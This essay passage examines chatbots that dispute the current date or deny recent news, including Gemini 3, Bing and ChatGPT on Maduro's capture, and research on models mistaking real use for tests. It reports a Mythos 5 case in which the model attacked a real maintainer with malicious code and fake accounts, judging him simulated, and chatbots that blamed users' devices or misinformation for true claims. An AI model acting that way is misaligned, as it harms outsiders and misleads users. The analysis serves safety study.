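The users disagreed about the cause. One wrote that Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models, had supplied the real date a few days earlier and then stopped. Another replied that models there have no tools unless the user turns them on, while the public Gemini app comes with several. A third found that the app gave the right date while AI Studio gave May 2024. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test in the thread, and it suggests that the cause was the software around the model. But the app and AI Studio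 probably differ in their system prompts as well as their tools, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prompt or a tool supplied the date.

### Gemini 3 and Karpathy's evidence

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had a longer argument with Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before Google released it. His account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model. Gemini kept disputing that the year was 2025 and giving reasons why he must be tricking it. When he gave it articles and images, it answered that he had made them with generative AI. It also cited details in the thumbnails of a Google image search as signs of forgery.

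Karpathy then noticed he had not turned on the model's Google Search tool. Once he did, Gemini searched the web and admitted its mistake. According to BusinessGhana, it wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for accusing him. It also confirmed news he had shown it earlier, including the delay of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which it had dismissed as fake.

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) attributes the episode to the missing search tool and to training data that ended in 2024. Karpathy thought he might have had an early version of the model "with a stale system prompt", another possible cause that the news reports mostly left out. If so, the prompt may have had a date line with an old date, and Gemini may have followed it over the user's date. That would be reasonable, since anyone can type a false date into a chat. The fix would then be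 to correct the date line, whereas a model with no date line needs one added.

Once the tool was on, the search results probably changed Gemini's answers, since its replies refer to them. But Google's tool may also have supplied the correct date, as OpenAI's seemed to for the developer in Bogotá, and nobody outside Google can separate the two effects from one conversation.

### Bing and the film that was not out yet

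Supplying the right date does not always prevent the error. Soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, an early user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. Bing answered that the film was not out yet, although it had been released on December 16, 2022.

Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces much of what followed. The user asked for the date, and Bing correctly gave February 12, 2023, but it would not change its answer about the film. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, quotes the reply combining the two claims: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022."

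When the user pointed out that 2022 could not be in the future, Bing removed the contradiction by changing the date to February 12, 2022. It told the user to wait about ten months for the film, which is correct counting from that date. Like Gemini two years later, the model kept the day and month and changed the year. When the user replied that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It ended by asking the user to admit the mistake, stop arguing or start a new conversation.

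A likely reason for the first error is that everything the model had learned about the film was written before its release. Users who extracted Bing's instructions found a line stating that its knowledge was current only until some point in 2021. Text from 2021 that gave the film's release date described it as a future event, and the model repeated both the date and that description. Giving a model the current date doesn't correct every description it learned of events that were still in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues later measured a similar mismatch between the year a model names and the year its verbs imply.

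The correct date may not have come from a date line. The rules that Willison quotes from the extracted prompt include the cutoff line but no date. The quoted text is probably accurate, since several people extracted nearly the same text, but the chatbot may have gotten the date from a later part of the prompt or from a web search. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) confirms only that the chatbot gave the correct date when asked directly.

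There is reasonable evidence that the conversation was real. Willison considered whether the screenshots were faked and decided they were not, because they resembled other odd exchanges with Bing and the user's Reddit history looked genuine. When Fortune showed Microsoft some of the replies, the company did not dispute them and said it expected mistakes during a preview.

Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five messages, because most of the strange behaviour appeared in long sessions. The limit probably helped with the hostility, since a false date in a conversation becomes part of the input for every later reply and the argument can escalate. But Bing's claim that the film was not out came in one of its first replies, so a shorter conversation would have contained the same mistake.

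### Gemini 3 and the real date as a hypothetical

Gemini 3 sometimes accepted a correct date in its answers while its reasoning treated the whole situation as an exercise. In February 2026, a user who relied on several AI models at work read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on some ordinary questions. The model could search the web, and at least one of the prompts gave the current date.

The user first asked who led the US Department of War. Gemini gave the right name, but in its reasoning it had taken the 2026 dates on its search results, and their references to a second Trump term, as signs of satire or an alternate reality. Asked which language models were at the frontier, it described real models released after its training as speculative. When the user asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered that the user might want a forecast written as though it were news.

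When asked about a podcast episode that the vice president had hosted, Gemini concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. It cited the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further support, although that date should have resolved its doubts about the results.

The user reported that the final answers were nearly always reasonable but took extra time and tokens, so someone who reads only the answers could easily miss the problem. The user's first attempt produced an example, which suggests that the behaviour was not rare for this model, but a handful of questions from one person who was already looking for it are not enough to estimate a rate. Google shows users a summary of the reasoning, so some of the wording may come from the summary.

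Another user, Williawa, reported that Gemini doubted it was November 2025 in a substantial fraction of their Cursor sessions, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Cursor has not always passed the date to its agent, so some of those sessions may have had no date line. But Williawa added that Gemini also doubted web search results, which a missing date line does not explain.

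### Why a real date can look invented

Training data that ends in December 2024 can mention November 2025 only in forecasts, schedules, novels and made-up examples. Any report in that data that describes November 2025 as the past must be invented. A model that learned this rule perfectly would be right about every page in its training data, but a year later it would wrongly treat nearly every news article it read as invented.

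Exercises for AI agents could strengthen the rule, because whoever writes one has to put dates on its emails and files. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, classified agents' remarks about their surroundings. In one example, an agent wondered whether the environment was "using a fake timestamp", which was a sensible suspicion because the scenario was constructed. The study separates remarks that attribute a single timestamp to the scenario's author from remarks that the whole environment is constructed. This distinction also matters in real use, because a model that doubts one timestamp can check it against a clock tool, but a model that doubts the whole setting can dismiss the clock too.

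A calculation with invented numbers shows why more evidence from the user may not help. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a prompt dated after its cutoff comes from a staged scenario. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour of staging. Each new piece of evidence divides the odds by

(chance of seeing it if the date is real) / (chance of seeing it if the scenario is staged).

A news article that the user pastes in is weak evidence that the year is really 2025, because anyone staging 2025 would also write articles from 2025. If the chance of seeing such an article is 90% when the date is real and 60% when it is staged, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. An article that the model finds with its own search tool is much harder to stage. If the chances are 90% and 5%, the ratio is 18.

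| Evidence | Odds of staging | Probability of staging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One pasted article | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Five pasted articles | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| One article from the model's own search | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |

Five pasted articles leave staging slightly more likely than not, while one search result makes it less likely than not. In practice, the pasted articles would count for even less because they all come from the same person. Models do not do this calculation, but its result matches what Karpathy saw. Nothing he pasted made any difference, and a search settled the matter at once.

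It also explains the later case in which searching did not help. If a model suspects that the search tool is part of the exercise, the results it sees are about as likely in an exercise as in real use. The ratio falls to roughly 1, and more results will not change the model's conclusion. A developer can then only change the starting probability, either in post-training or in the system prompt, by telling the model to expect people to use it long after its data ends. Anthropic's "highly informed individual" instruction does something close to this.

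This explanation is plausible, but the reports can't confirm it. The people who posted them couldn't see the models' training data, and a model's own account of why it doubted a date may be wrong.

### How often models take the date as a sign of a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, put about one pair in nine in the wrong order, so models can be expected to mistake some real conversations for tests.

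Style affects these judgements, so a real conversation can look like a test for reasons unrelated to its content. The models generally rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the assistant's replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts, though it should have had no influence.

Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning probably underestimates how often they recognise one, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues cite published rates of less than 1% for models that do not reason before answering, up to a third of runs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one set of safety tests, and a rise from 20% to 80% during training for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures cover suspicion for any reason, so they don't show how often the date was the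 cue.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called its targets "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model had concluded this, and also includes a figure for dates.

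They listed 15 clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated and counted how often models gave them. One common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human developers also have. The list also includes an item about dates, labelled 1%. That low figure reveals little about the chats with Gemini, because the question here was whether a person was real, and the date had no obvious bearing on the answer. A model that reads news from a year after its cutoff has much more reason to think about the date.

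The investigation also shows that a correct belief may not change what a model does. The researchers recreated the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 facts to the model's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 facts. A section telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Bing similarly gave the right date when asked and then reasoned from the wrong one, though the two failures may have different causes. Every invalid reason on the list supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated, which let Mythos 5 finish its task, whereas Gemini had nothing comparable to gain from insisting that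 it was 2024.

It is hard to predict how a model will behave when it mistakes a real situation for an invented one. *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that a model may behave better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, but may do things it would otherwise refuse to do if it thinks it is solving a puzzle or playing a part in a story. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models describe real use as a simulation, and recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that nothing is real.

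### Denying an event from the same morning

A model can deny recent news without disputing the date. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. in New York, Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, why this had happened. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or social media had misled the user; Perplexity also rejected the premise and blamed misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

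Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, so reports of the capture were available that morning to a system that searched for them.

Wired said the denials were expected because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagreed. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the first answer. The researchers concluded that the software that controls when ChatGPT searches had failed to trigger a search. Searching costs money and slows down the reply, so assistants don't search for every question.

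The argument is good, although it rests on one answer from each day. Far more articles were available on January 5 than a few hours after the raid, which could also have made a search more likely. But the change seems to have come quickly, since a commenter on Slashdot got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the afternoon of January 3. Perplexity gave Wired a different explanation for its own mistake, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted fewer resources to it.

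A failure to search explains why the chatbots lacked the news, but not why they denied it. Without a search, an assistant with a September 2024 cutoff is about 15 months behind, so the only sound answer is that it cannot know. Perplexity came close when it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which was true and allowed for later changes, but the same reply dismissed the reports as probable misinformation. Anthropic wrote its rule against confirming or denying events after the cutoff for this situation. Claude gave a better answer, but it may have searched, so its answer isn't evidence that the rule works.

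CJR points out that a confident denial may do further harm by persuading users that somebody has manipulated them. It also objects to Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past, because users would still have to guess when a chatbot has not searched. CJR considers the failure a defect in a product that advertises current information.

*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, April 2026) reproduces a long conversation in which a blogger was still arguing with ChatGPT, months later, about Maduro and about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. By then, thin early coverage could no longer explain ChatGPT's errors. The post records only one user's conversation, so we can't tell from it how many others got a correct answer to the same question.

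Asking the assistant to search often solves the problem. Another commenter on Slashdot wrote that Claude sometimes says an event is too recent for it to know about, but will look it up and describe it accurately if told to. But this depends on the user noticing the mistake. Wired's reporters knew that Maduro was in custody, and Karpathy knew what year it was, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true may believe the denial.
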